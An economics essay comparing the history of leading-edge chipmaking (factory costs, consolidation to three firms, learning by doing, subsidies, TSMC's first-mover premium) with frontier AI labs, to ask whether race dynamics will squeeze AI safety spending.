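# What the history of chip manufacturing predicts about safety spending in frontier AI labs

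## The question, the two industries and the terms

Leading-edge chip manufacturing means making computer chips with the most advanced technology in commercial production at a given time. New generations of the technology have tended to cost more than the ones they replaced, and most manufacturers have dropped out. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, tmychow's essay on investing in AI companies, counts 26 firms that made chips of the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s and three that made the 7-nanometre generation in 2020. Some writers expect a similar decline in the number of frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

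That expectation bears on safety spending, meaning the money, staff, computing power and delay that a firm accepts to prevent harm. Economists have modeled how the reward for being first changes what a lab spends on safety, but nobody can yet check those models against a finished AI race. Chipmaking has been through several decades of a race that looks comparable, and its costs, leads and dropouts are on record. How much that record can predict about AI depends on how alike the two businesses are.

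### What a chip factory sells and what a lab sells

A chip factory, or fab, sells precise manufacturing. It builds many chips on each wafer, a thin disc of purified silicon. A chip consists mostly of transistors, tiny switches that represent the ones and zeros of computing. Packing them closer together usually makes the chip faster or reduces its power use. The industry moves to smaller transistors in generations of manufacturing technology called process nodes, which have names such as 7 or 3 nanometres. The number once measured a part of the transistor but is now only a label.

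Early chip companies designed and manufactured their own chips. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) dates the change to 1987, when Morris Chang founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) with the Taiwanese government and the electronics firm Philips. TSMC became a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, so companies such as Nvidia could design chips without owning a factory.

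The foundry's customers expect every new node to arrive on schedule with a real gain in performance, according to a briefing by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026). The briefing puts the price of a leading-edge factory at $10–20 billion and that of a single top-end lithography machine, the tool that prints the circuit patterns, at more than $400 million. These costs are fixed, meaning they do not grow with the quantity sold, and largely sunk, meaning a firm that left the business could not recover most of the money. Spending continues after the factory is built. The blog Conversable Economist (2025) cites an estimate that TSMC's capital spending typically takes 30–50% of its revenue, not counting research.

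A frontier lab sells access to a model. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds to what a user types. The lab normally keeps that file to itself and runs the model on data-centre computers, many of them owned by other companies. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists three ways Anthropic charges for its Claude models: developers pay per token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), large companies reserve capacity at a fixed rate, and individuals subscribe, from $20 a month.

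Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to its stock-market prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it for users. TSMC's position is simpler because, as a pure foundry, it doesn't sell its own chips in competition with its customers.

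The largest difference is how easily the product can be copied. Every extra wafer needs silicon and machine time, and a rival who buys a finished chip learns little about how to manufacture one. A model's weights, by contrast, are software. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a long technical comparison of computer hardware and AI systems, argues that the chip analogy breaks down at this point because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and a competitor who never obtains them can still capture part of the model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

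### Where the comparison comes from

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger compared the two industries in an online comment on *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller's history of the semiconductor industry. He claimed only that competition over chips is "not the worst analogy" for what competition over large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could become. He relied mainly on two stories from the book. The Soviet Union stayed five to ten years behind American firms even though it stole designs and machines in bulk and made chips a national priority. Intel relied on its near-monopoly in processors and tried too late to become a foundry and a designer of graphics chips. Roger thought leading AI labs might follow Intel's path, and that if AI progress turned out fairly slow, the ability to make money from AI might determine who ended up ahead.

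Roger cautioned that algorithms and weights might be much easier to steal than the ability to make chips, which would weaken the Soviet lesson in particular. Roger also first thought the AI business could match the chip industry's scale within a few years, then changed this to a decade or two after a reader objected. The revised estimate now looks too cautious, at least on investment. Roger was thinking of hundreds of billions of dollars a year across a whole industry, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion, presumably spread over many years. Revenue is further behind the chip industry's scale. Roger's comment is about markets and geopolitics and does not mention safety spending.

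Aguirre's paper, despite a title that suggests the same comparison, treats labs and fabs as stages of one supply chain. Lithography companies build the machines, fabricators use them to make chips, designers such as Nvidia sell the chips, cloud providers fill data centres with them, and labs rent the data centres. In May 2024 Aguirre counted one lithography firm at the frontier, one or two fabricators and two designers of the most advanced AI chips, against "perhaps three to fifteen" frontier labs. Aguirre found that firms at each stage had come to dominate mostly by outgrowing their rivals, and seldom by buying them. These findings are not a forecast that the number of labs will shrink as the number of fabs did. Aguirre leaves the question of competition among labs open, noting that fewer rivals might mean less racing but also more power in fewer hands.

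The forecast is in tmychow's essay, which argues that fewer firms can afford to stay at the frontier as the cost keeps rising, and that labs are following the same path as foundries. The comparison is loose, because the essay draws on two different chip businesses, Intel's long hold on the processor market and the shrinking number of foundries, and it is not obvious which one a lab resembles. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes future labs as "fabless" designers, firms that own a design and hire others to make it. That fits how labs rent their computing, but not as well with their spending, which is on the scale of a foundry's or larger.

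### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for expecting chip history to repeat itself in AI, with safety as the casualty, runs like this:

1. The cost of staying at the frontier outgrows what most firms can finance.
2. Being first pays much more than being second.
3. That reward pushes firms to speed up.
4. Safety competes with speed for the same money, staff and computing power.
5. AI resembles chipmaking closely enough for the comparison to hold.

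If all five are true, a few very rich labs end up racing one another, and each has reason to spend less on safety than it would if it could take its time.

For chips, the premise about cost rests on Rock's law, the observation that the price of a new factory doubles about every four years, named after the Intel board member Arthur Rock. The history is in "Why only a few firms still make the most advanced chips", and the evidence on labs is in "Whether rising costs will leave only a few frontier labs".

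The claim about being first concerns returns, which here means the extra money a firm earns by arriving before its rivals and how quickly that advantage shrinks as they catch up. Labs and their backers talk as if the returns were large. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is telling investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its annual revenue, and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, at about 800 times its annual revenue. Those valuations show that investors expect a huge market, but they are weaker evidence that one lab will take it, since the same investors often back several labs. The venture firm Sequoia Capital, as tmychow notes, has put money into seven AI labs, though it would have little reason to back so many if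 it were sure that one would win and knew which. The sections "What being first was worth to a chipmaker" and "How long a lead lasts in AI" cover what a lead has actually earned.

How hard firms compete depends on how close the contest is as well as on the size of the prize. A firm far enough ahead can coast, and one too far behind may stop trying. Intel had the biggest reward in its industry and then, in tmychow's account, stagnated for a decade. The section "How a prize for arriving first affects speed and safety" covers the models of these effects.

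*Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper arguing for systems of many specialised models, states the usual premise that labs rush to release because they expect a winner-take-all market, and that this rush conflicts with safety. The trade-off is clearest for delay, because rivals can catch up during a month of extra testing. It is less clear for money, because some safety work also improves the product, and a lab would pay for that work even without rivals. "What chipmakers spent on preventing harm" covers spending in the chip industry, and "When a lab has its own reasons to spend on safety" and "What frontier labs have spent and promised" cover the labs.

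The two industries do not currently look alike from the outside. About 92% of leading-edge manufacturing of logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, takes place in Taiwan, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, while no single provider held a fifth of the usage of frontier models in July 2026. The comparison therefore assumes that AI will come to look like chipmaking, and much of the evidence in the AI sections bears on that assumption. "Agreements among rivals in chips and in AI" examines whether labs could cooperate as chipmakers sometimes have, and "What chip history does and does not predict" puts the findings together.

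Some of the premises can be false without undermining the others. Labs could race and skimp on safety in an industry of fifteen firms as well as in one of three, so the worry about racing would remain even if the premise about cost were false. The premise about resemblance matters only if chips are used as evidence. The premise about cost could even count against the conclusion, if Aguirre is right that fewer rivals might race less.

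### Few firms, interchangeable products, and whose harm it is

Consolidation is a fall in the number of firms able to compete at the frontier. Commoditization means that buyers treat rival products as interchangeable, so price falls towards the cost of supply. An industry can be both consolidated and commoditized, though people often confuse the two because they assume that an industry with few firms must be comfortably profitable. Memory chips are the standard example: only a handful of makers remain, and buyers can usually swap one maker's standard chips for another's.

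Forecasts differ on whether AI models will become a commodity or a few labs will capture much of their value. According to tmychow, the outcome depends on whether models keep improving. If they stop, open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, will turn the labs' product into a commodity. If more computing power keeps producing better models, only a few labs will survive the expense, and they will capture much of the value. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* predicts that only a few model companies will survive, but that their product will still become more like a commodity because weights are so easy to copy.

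The kind of competition a lab faces strongly affects whether it can pay for safety. A lab with few rivals and a product that buyers cannot get elsewhere has profits it could spend on precautions, though it may choose not to. A lab selling a commodity lacks those profits, and if a precaution adds to its costs without a benefit buyers can see, a competitor who skips it can undercut its price. The number of firms alone does not show which situation the labs are in.

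The word "safety" also covers two kinds of spending with different motives. One kind protects the customer. A foundry tests its chips because a buyer who receives bad ones will complain, sue or go elsewhere, and a lab has the same reason to stop its model from leaking a client's files. The firm that pays for these precautions also gets most of the benefit, and competition may well increase the spending.

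Shared harm, which economists call an externality, is harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers, or on all firms at once. An example is solvent that seeps from a chip factory into a town's drinking water, which no buyer of the chips will notice. In AI the feared cases are far bigger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus adds that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. The law can make a company pay for harm only up to what it owns and has insured, so a profit-seeking firm has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount.

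Preventing shared harm can also cost a lab sales. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On the first half's revenue alone, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Many of those customers may have harmed nobody, but catching them sooner would have meant giving up revenue, in many cases to protect people who are not customers.

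## Why only a few firms still make the most advanced chips

The price of a chip factory has climbed for as long as the industry has existed, and most of the firms that once made the most advanced chips have stopped trying to. Only three remain. Rising cost is part of the reason, but cost alone would have left many more. The way chipmakers compete and learn has also reduced the number of firms, while governments have worked against this decline.

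### What a factory costs

Until the early 2000s, the cost of a leading chip factory doubled about every four years, as Rock's law predicts. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), puts that cost at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, the low billions by the early 2000s, and $10–20 billion or more today. The rise from a few million to a couple of billion is about nine doublings in roughly 34 years.

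Factory costs have risen more slowly since then. An article on the engineering website EmbeddedRelated compares factories that cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 with TSMC's 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, priced at $19.45 billion in 2018. The cost grew 13.7% a year, doubling every five and a half years. If Rock's law had held exactly, the price would have reached $48 billion.

Most of the cost of a new factory is equipment, which made up about 80% in 1996, according to an estimate in the same article. The machines cost more with each node because the easy ways of shrinking a transistor ran out. According to Communications of the ACM, engineers in the 1990s could mostly follow a method from IBM's Robert Dennard, making every part of the transistor smaller in proportion. By the early 2000s some insulating layers were only a few atoms thick and current leaked through them, so each further step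 needed new materials or a new shape of transistor. Lithography was also stuck for years at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the next usable wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, required new light sources and optics.

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, estimate that a factory costs $7 billion and that designing a new generation of chips and getting it into production costs roughly as much again. They add that Intel's fixed costs overtook its variable costs in 2014, for the first time since computers spread through the economy in the 1990s. A factory takes several years to build, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), so a firm has to commit much of this money before it has customers for the new node.

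Profits from the previous two nodes pay for the next factory, according to EmbeddedRelated. A firm that misses a node therefore loses sales and, with them, the money it needs to catch up. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, said in 1995, "What has come to worry me most recently is the increasing cost." The magazine article that quoted him predicted that smaller firms would give up first, leaving fewer chip producers.

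### From about 25 manufacturers to three

Thompson and Spanuth count 25 manufacturers of cutting-edge chips at the start of the millennium, close to tmychow's count of 26 for the 130-nanometre node. By 2018, all but three had stopped investing enough to stay at the cutting edge.

Few of the firms that stopped making the most advanced chips went bankrupt. Some kept running older factories, and others kept designing chips and paid a foundry to make them. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, spun off its factories in 2009 as a new foundry, GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then bought Chartered Semiconductor, a Singapore foundry, and took over IBM's chip factories in 2015, so three manufacturers had already become one before the last round of exits.

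On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries (2018) announced that it was putting its 7-nanometre program on hold indefinitely and moving its engineers to improved versions of its 14- and 12-nanometre processes. The company was already installing its first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, and less than a year earlier its executives had told reporters that 7-nanometre chips would be in at least limited production by the end of 2018. The company said too few customers needed the new process to make it profitable (IEEE Spectrum, *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*). UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, also gave up on 7 nanometres that summer.

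Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer who led the industry's technology roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that only a company with perhaps $30 billion or more in annual revenue could fund both leading-edge research and the factories to go with it. GlobalFoundries had revenue of about $6 billion in 2018. It also offered little that customers could not get elsewhere, since TSMC was already making many of AMD's most advanced chips.

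The three that remained were TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and Claire Troadec, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, still counts all three in 2026. Even three may be too high a count, since TSMC and Samsung hold the vast majority of capacity below 10 nanometres. Node names also no longer match between firms, and Troadec rates Intel's "18A" process, nominally 1.8 nanometres, as similar to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

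The industry is much less concentrated away from the leading edge. Most of the world's chipmaking capacity is in older nodes, especially those between 22 and 90 nanometres, which are used to make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. TSMC was still selling its 180-nanometre process two decades after introducing it.

### How many firms a market can carry

A simple model shows how fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose buyers together spend a fixed sum S on chips whatever the price (unit-elastic demand). If n identical firms make Q chips in total, the price P is S/Q. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to take part, plus c per chip, and chooses how many chips to make while taking its rivals' output as given.

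A firm that makes one more chip gains the price P, but the extra chip lowers the price of all the others by P/Q. Since the firm sells Q/n chips, it loses P/n on them. It therefore adds chips until P − P/n equals c, which leaves a margin of P/n on each chip, or one nth of the price. Its revenue is S/n, so before fixed cost it earns

S/n × 1/n = S/n².

Firms enter as long as each firm's operating profit, S/n², covers its fixed cost F, where S is total market sales and n is the number of firms. The number that survives is therefore √(S/F), rounded down. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) takes this formula from John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). S and F must cover the same period, such as one year.

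In a market of $100 billion where each firm has a fixed cost of $4 billion, the formula gives the square root of 25, or five firms. Each earns $4 billion, exactly enough to cover its fixed cost. If the fixed cost doubles to $8 billion, the formula gives 3.5, so three firms survive. Each now earns $11.1 billion before fixed cost, and a fourth firm would cut that to $6.25 billion, too little to cover the fixed cost.

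| Market revenue (S) | Fixed cost (F) | Firms that survive | Each earns before fixed cost | Price above the cost of one more chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | $4.0 billion | 25% |
| $100 billion | $8 billion | 3 | $11.1 billion | 50% |
| $200 billion | $8 billion | 5 | $8.0 billion | 25% |
| $200 billion | $12 billion | 4 | $12.5 billion | 33% |

Because the formula takes a square root, the number of firms falls slowly as cost rises. For the number to fall from 25 to three, the ratio of S to F would have to shrink about 69-fold, and it has shrunk far less than that. Even if the price of a factory has risen tenfold since 2002, chip sales more than tripled between 2002 and 2018, so the formula would give about 14 firms.

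One reason for the gap is that the 25 firms were never competing for a single pool of revenue. When AMD and IBM ran their own factories, each factory mostly served its owner's products. Foundries made it possible to pool that demand, and many of the firms that stopped making the most advanced chips became foundry customers. According to ICLE, rising factory costs made it wasteful for every chip company to keep its own plant, while standard design tools made it easy to send a design to someone else's. Companies without factories now make up about 90% of all semiconductor firms, according to the working paper *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026).

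The formula also assumes fairly gentle competition. Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce keep a profit margin, but firms that sell identical goods and undercut one another on price can eliminate it, leaving room for very few firms in the market. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016), a survey of such models, lists the toughness of price competition, market size and economies of scale as the factors that determine the number of firms. In Britain, a 1956 law led companies to abandon their price-fixing agreements. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (Symeonidis, 1999) compared the affected industries with others and found that, where technology sets the cost of entry, tougher competition raised the market share of the five largest firms by about six percentage points.

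### When firms raise the cost themselves

So far we have treated F as set by technology. Sutton's main point was that in some industries firms choose it, because they can spend more on research or advertising to win customers from rivals. Winning is worth more in a bigger market, so firms are willing to spend more. Past a certain market size, growth raises spending per firm and need not make room for new firms. In the table, a $200 billion market where rivals have bid the fixed cost up to $12 billion holds four firms, while a $100 billion market with a fixed cost of $4 billion holds five.

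The British data fit this. Symeonidis found that concentration fell as markets grew in industries with ordinary set-up costs, but not in those that spent heavily on advertising or research. Concentration isn't necessarily bad for buyers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, prices rise as the number of firms falls, but quality rises faster.

How much firms escalate their spending depends on how many customers they can win by outspending their rivals. *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, explains that Sutton called this quantity alpha in a later book, *Technology and Market Structure*. Alpha seems to be high for leading-edge chips. A phone maker that needs the best process will move its orders to whoever has it, and according to ICLE, a foundry that falls one generation behind can lose customers for years. Buyers of 90-nanometre chips for washing machines have little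 reason to switch, which would explain why so many firms still make those chips.

Physics determines what a given node costs, but firms choose whether to move to the next one, and GlobalFoundries and UMC both survived by choosing not to. The spending figures also look consistent with Sutton's mechanism. According to ICLE, research and capital spending by US chip companies grew from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024, but stayed near 30% of their revenue throughout. If fixed costs grow in proportion to sales, the ratio S/F stays constant and a growing market adds no firms.

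The formula gives a rough check on the count of three firms. When the last firm in the market just breaks even, its fixed cost is S/n² and its revenue is S/n, so its fixed cost is 1/n of its revenue. TSMC's capital spending is 30–50% of its revenue, which would correspond to a market of two or three firms. The match is only approximate, because TSMC also spends ahead of its own growth and makes a good profit, but two or three is much closer to the actual number than the 14 firms that cost alone would leave.

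### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost that comes with accumulated production. In chipmaking it works mainly by raising yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be defective early in a product's life, and that this figure can fall below 10% with experience. The paper uses 32 firms' quarterly sales from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the memory that holds a computer's working data.

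No firm publishes its unit costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of competition much like the one above. They assumed that a firm's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time its experience doubles, where experience is the firm's own past output plus some fraction of everyone else's. They found that costs fell by about 20% per doubling on average, ranging from 10% to 27% across chip types. A firm learned roughly 0.3 times as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

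Learning from rivals' output greatly reduces a leader's cost advantage. If a leader had made eight million chips and a follower one million, and firms learned only from their own output, the leader would be three doublings ahead and its unit cost would be about half the follower's. If each rival chip counts as 0.3 of a chip, the leader has the equivalent of 8.3 million chips of experience and the follower has 3.4 million, so the leader's cost is only about 25% lower. A lead in volume still helps, but a follower can stay in business, which may be part of why an average of 18 firms made each type of memory chip in those years.

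Goldberg and colleagues did a similar exercise for other kinds of chips, using 17,089 survey responses from chip buyers between 2004 and 2019. In their equation, the cost of making one more wafer depends on the supplier's country, the technology, the quarter, the chip's complexity and local wages, and it falls as a power of experience. Experience is the country's own past output of that technology, plus 18% of its past output of other technologies, plus 14% of other countries' past output of the same technology. They treat each country as a single firm because the survey records which country a wafer came from but not which firm made it.

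Goldberg and colleagues estimate that each doubling of experience cuts cost by about 22%. A country learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from a foreign one, but foreign output is often more than seven times larger, so it may contribute more learning in total. The 22% estimate depends heavily on those spillovers. When they let suppliers learn only from their own output of the same technology, the rate was 4.5%, and when they added learning from a supplier's other technologies, it was 12.4%.

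The jump comes from how latecomers behave. China began selling 90-nanometre wafers at a much lower price than Taiwan and Japan had, and then cut its price only slowly. A model without spillovers implies that China barely learned, while a model with them implies that it learned from others before it started. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out that subsidies for launching a new product produced the same pattern, though they also find it in other follower countries and another class of chips. The figures have also changed between drafts. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of the first version, gave 4.7% for the rate now estimated at 12.4%.

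It is less clear whether a leader can carry its experience from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found little sign of this in memory chips, with a marginally significant effect in only two of seven generations. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found it across the generations of another type of memory chip, and Goldberg and colleagues found it in processors and similar chips. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that learning results from deliberate work on yields, not from volume alone, and that a firm loses some of it when it moves a process to another plant.

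Learning by doing mostly favours firms with high volume, and foundries have that volume because they pool many customers' orders. It also makes leaders price aggressively, since each extra wafer sold today lowers their future costs. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that Taiwanese wafers would have cost about 9% more if their makers had ignored this effect, a larger difference than for any other country. Smaller firms then have to match prices that their own costs don't justify.

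### Memory chips: three firms and a commodity

Memory makers face all of these pressures while selling a standard product. Irwin and Klenow could treat each type of DRAM as having one market price, whoever made it. Siebert and Zulehner write in *The Impact of Market Demand and Innovation* that a maker has to recover the sunk cost of each new generation to survive. It has to do so at a price it cannot control.

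This leads almost automatically to price wars. When memory is scarce, every maker builds factories, and they open together a few years later. The construction money has already been spent, so it makes financial sense to run each plant as long as the price covers materials, power and labour. Prices can therefore stay below full cost for a long time, until a maker runs out of money. In the glut that began in 2007, the German maker Qimonda ran out and filed for insolvency in January 2009. Elpida, which Japanese electronics companies had formed by merging their memory businesses, filed for bankruptcy in February 2012, and the American firm Micron bought it the following year. Some makers had also tried fixing prices (see "Agreements among rivals in chips and in AI").

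Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are the three main remaining producers of ordinary memory chips. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the same three as the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits beside AI processors. Even with so few suppliers, ordinary memory has not become a premium product, and its price still depends on whether there is a glut or a shortage.

Memory chips are in short supply in 2026. Troadec describes AI demand as unprecedented and says the established makers are giving priority to servers and data centres. The shortage lets these makers charge more, but new factories could end it. Troadec thinks the Chinese makers CXMT and YMTC could meanwhile gain market share in memory for cars and consumer devices.

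### Subsidies

Governments have worked against consolidation almost everywhere. The average chip-producing country or region spent about $12.8 billion supporting its industry between 2010 and 2022, according to NBER's summary of work by Goldberg and colleagues. Such support dates back to the industry's early years. The US military bought 72% of all integrated circuits made in 1965 and required its contractors to share technology. South Korea's government paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s. Taiwan's government ran a public pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA, then transferred what it had learned to new private firms, including UMC and TSMC.

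Goldberg and colleagues also estimate the support indirectly. After allowing for wages, complexity, technology and experience, they find that costs from 2004 to 2019 were lower than Taiwan's by 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China and 4.3% in the United States. They attribute the difference to subsidies, but their estimates would also include the effect of anything else that lowers a country's costs and is missing from their equation.

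Aid of this kind can keep a lagging firm in business. Hynix, which became SK Hynix, nearly collapsed in the early 2000s, and Korean banks, several of them state-owned, refinanced it. The United States treated the rescue as a subsidy and put duties on Hynix's chips. The company is now one of the three makers of the memory that AI processors depend on. Japan's government put money into another memory maker, Elpida, in 2009, but Elpida still failed.

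The free-entry formula shows why such support tends to spread. With a market of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $8 billion, a fourth firm cuts each firm's earnings to $6.25 billion, so a government that wants to keep the fourth firm in business must give it $1.75 billion. The other three firms now have the same shortfall, so their governments have a reason to pay too. Supporting all four costs taxpayers $7 billion for each period that the fixed cost covers.

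At the leading edge, governments have mostly paid existing makers to stay or to build at home. In 2022 the United States set aside $39 billion under the CHIPS Act. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET, recommended using the money for one Intel factory, one Samsung factory and two TSMC factories, because one company's logic chips cannot simply replace another's in a shortage. The US government has since taken a stake in Intel, which has lost its lead (see "What being first was worth to a chipmaker"). Japan is instead backing a new company, Rapidus.

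China has found it much harder to reach the frontier by spending. It has supported chipmaking since the 1960s, and in 2014 it set up a national fund that Goldberg and colleagues value at $47 billion. Yet they find that China had not reached the frontier in any part of the supply chain, though its subsidies were not unusual for the size of its economy. They attribute the gap to differences in access to know-how. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies and could license or otherwise obtain American technology, while China's home market for chips was long too small for it to bargain for that technology. They found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. China's spending has added capacity instead. Troadec puts its share of global foundry capacity at about 21%, mostly in older nodes.

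## What being first was worth to a chipmaker

Of the three firms that kept paying for new nodes, only TSMC has clearly earned its money back. Part of that return came from reaching new nodes before its rivals. TSMC's earnings per wafer show how large this reward was, and the time it could keep charging more after a competitor arrived shows how long the reward lasted.

### Sales and profit per wafer

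A foundry's revenue per wafer is its sales divided by the number of wafers it ships. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* cites the market research firm IC Insights, which found that TSMC's revenue per wafer rose 13% from 2014 to 2019. Over the same period it fell 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC, China's largest foundry. TSMC was the only one of the four making 7-nanometre chips in 2019. The smallest the others made were 12 or 14 nanometres. In 2020, when TSMC was also making 5-nanometre chips, it took in $1,634 per wafer. That was 66% more than GlobalFoundries and over twice as much as UMC or SMIC, according to Evertiq's *Revenue per wafer climbs as demand surges* (2021).

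These averages mix old and new nodes, so they mainly show that TSMC sold more wafers from new ones. Wafers from newer nodes have long cost much more. *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement* (Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, 2017) analysed 6,253 wafer purchases between 2004 and 2010. A 65-nanometre wafer cost about twice as much as a 180-nanometre wafer of the same size and complexity, and a 45-nanometre wafer cost 2.6 times as much. Prices at today's leading edge are far higher. I-Connect007 (2025) reported that in September 2025 Samsung cut the price of its 2-nanometre wafers to about $20,000 each to undercut TSMC.

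Newer wafers also cost more to make, so margins are a better guide than prices. Every October TSMC forecasts its fourth-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. The forecasts were 51.5–53.5% in TSMC (2023), 57–59% in TSMC (2024) and 59–61% in TSMC (2025). For the end of 2026 TSMC expects 65–67%, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). 2023 was a weak year because customers were still using up their stocks of chips, but the forecast margin kept rising through 2026.

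Little of this profit comes in a node's first months. TSMC warned in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that starting up 2-nanometre production would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin. The margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the next quarter. In that quarter 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of wafer revenue, against 33% for 3 nanometres, 28% for 5 and 10% for 7, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. ICLE cites an outside estimate that TSMC's most profitable node in 2024 was 7 nanometres, by then about six years old. A node is probably most profitable several years in, when few chips are defective and the foundry has written off most of the machines.

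TSMC could probably charge more than it does. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe its 3-nanometre capacity as the main limit on the supply of AI chips. They cite a projection that AI processors will take 60% of that capacity in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. TSMC rations the wafers among its customers instead of raising the price until demand falls. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think it does this to help the market grow so that it can collect the revenue later. If so, its 66% margin understates what its lead is worth to buyers.

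TSMC's market share is harder to establish than its margin because most published figures cover Taiwan as a whole. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at more than 78%, which includes UMC. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has reason to stress the island's importance. Taiwan also has roughly 92% of leading-edge logic chips, and that share is essentially all TSMC's, since UMC gave up on 7 nanometres.

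### The same wafer at two prices

The purchases that Byrne and colleagues studied come close to isolating the value of being first, because foundries in different countries were selling technically identical wafers. Chinese foundries charged 17% less than Taiwanese ones and usually started making each technology at least two years later. In this survey, comparing the two countries is nearly the same as comparing SMIC with TSMC, since SMIC made most of China's output and TSMC most of Taiwan's.

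The gap was widest at the start. *Price and Quality Dispersion in an Offshoring Market* (Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, 2013), an earlier version of the study, estimated it at 39% in the year China entered and 10% five years later. Taiwan's share of world foundry capacity fell from 63% in 2000 to 48% in 2006 and was back at 50% in 2011, while China's rose from 7% to 22%.

Byrne and colleagues argue that better quality explains only part of the price gap between TSMC and the Chinese foundries, because a fixed difference in quality would have kept the gap constant, and it shrank. The gap could also have shrunk if the Chinese foundries had started with poor yields and caught up, but the researchers' yield data and interviews made this very unlikely. They therefore treat the last 10% as a real difference in quality, and the rest as a premium that customers paid because switching foundries was difficult.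 In their summary on VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, that premium made up 60% of the gap two and a half years after China's entry.

### Why customers stayed

Each chip is designed for one foundry's process. The foundry prints each layer through a patterned plate called a mask. A full set of masks cost more than $1 million in those years, and no other foundry could use it. At the survey's average price of about $1,200 a wafer, switching to a foundry that charged 17% less would have saved a customer about $205 a wafer. The customer would have had to buy nearly 4,900 more wafers of the same design to recover the cost of new masks, and more to cover the engineers' time. Since most designs stay in production for five years or less, many customers did better to wait and choose a foundry again for their next chip.

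Byrne and colleagues built a model to see whether this was enough to explain the price gap. A leader sells alone in the first period, then a follower enters with a lower unit cost, 1.0 against the leader's 1.2. Each buyer pays 0.5 to start production at either firm and pays it again to switch. Buyers with complicated designs also pay extra to use the follower. The leader could cut its price to win new buyers, but it keeps the price fairly high to earn more from old ones, who would have to pay 0.5 to leave. Once the old buyers' chips go out of production, the leader has to compete harder for new buyers, and the price gap narrows.

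In the model, the gap is about 40% when the follower arrives and about 20% a period later. (Both are log differences, which are close to percentages when small.) Byrne and colleagues chose the leader's cost to make the first number match the real market, but they did nothing to make the gap shrink, so the fall is some evidence that switching costs were responsible.

The first firm also gets the first wave of orders, and the experience of filling them lowers its costs. Even a short lead can decide who gets those orders. ICLE says TSMC was six to nine months ahead of Samsung at 5 nanometres, around 2020, and won almost all the big orders for phone chips. TSMC can also reuse 85–90% of one generation's production tools in the next.

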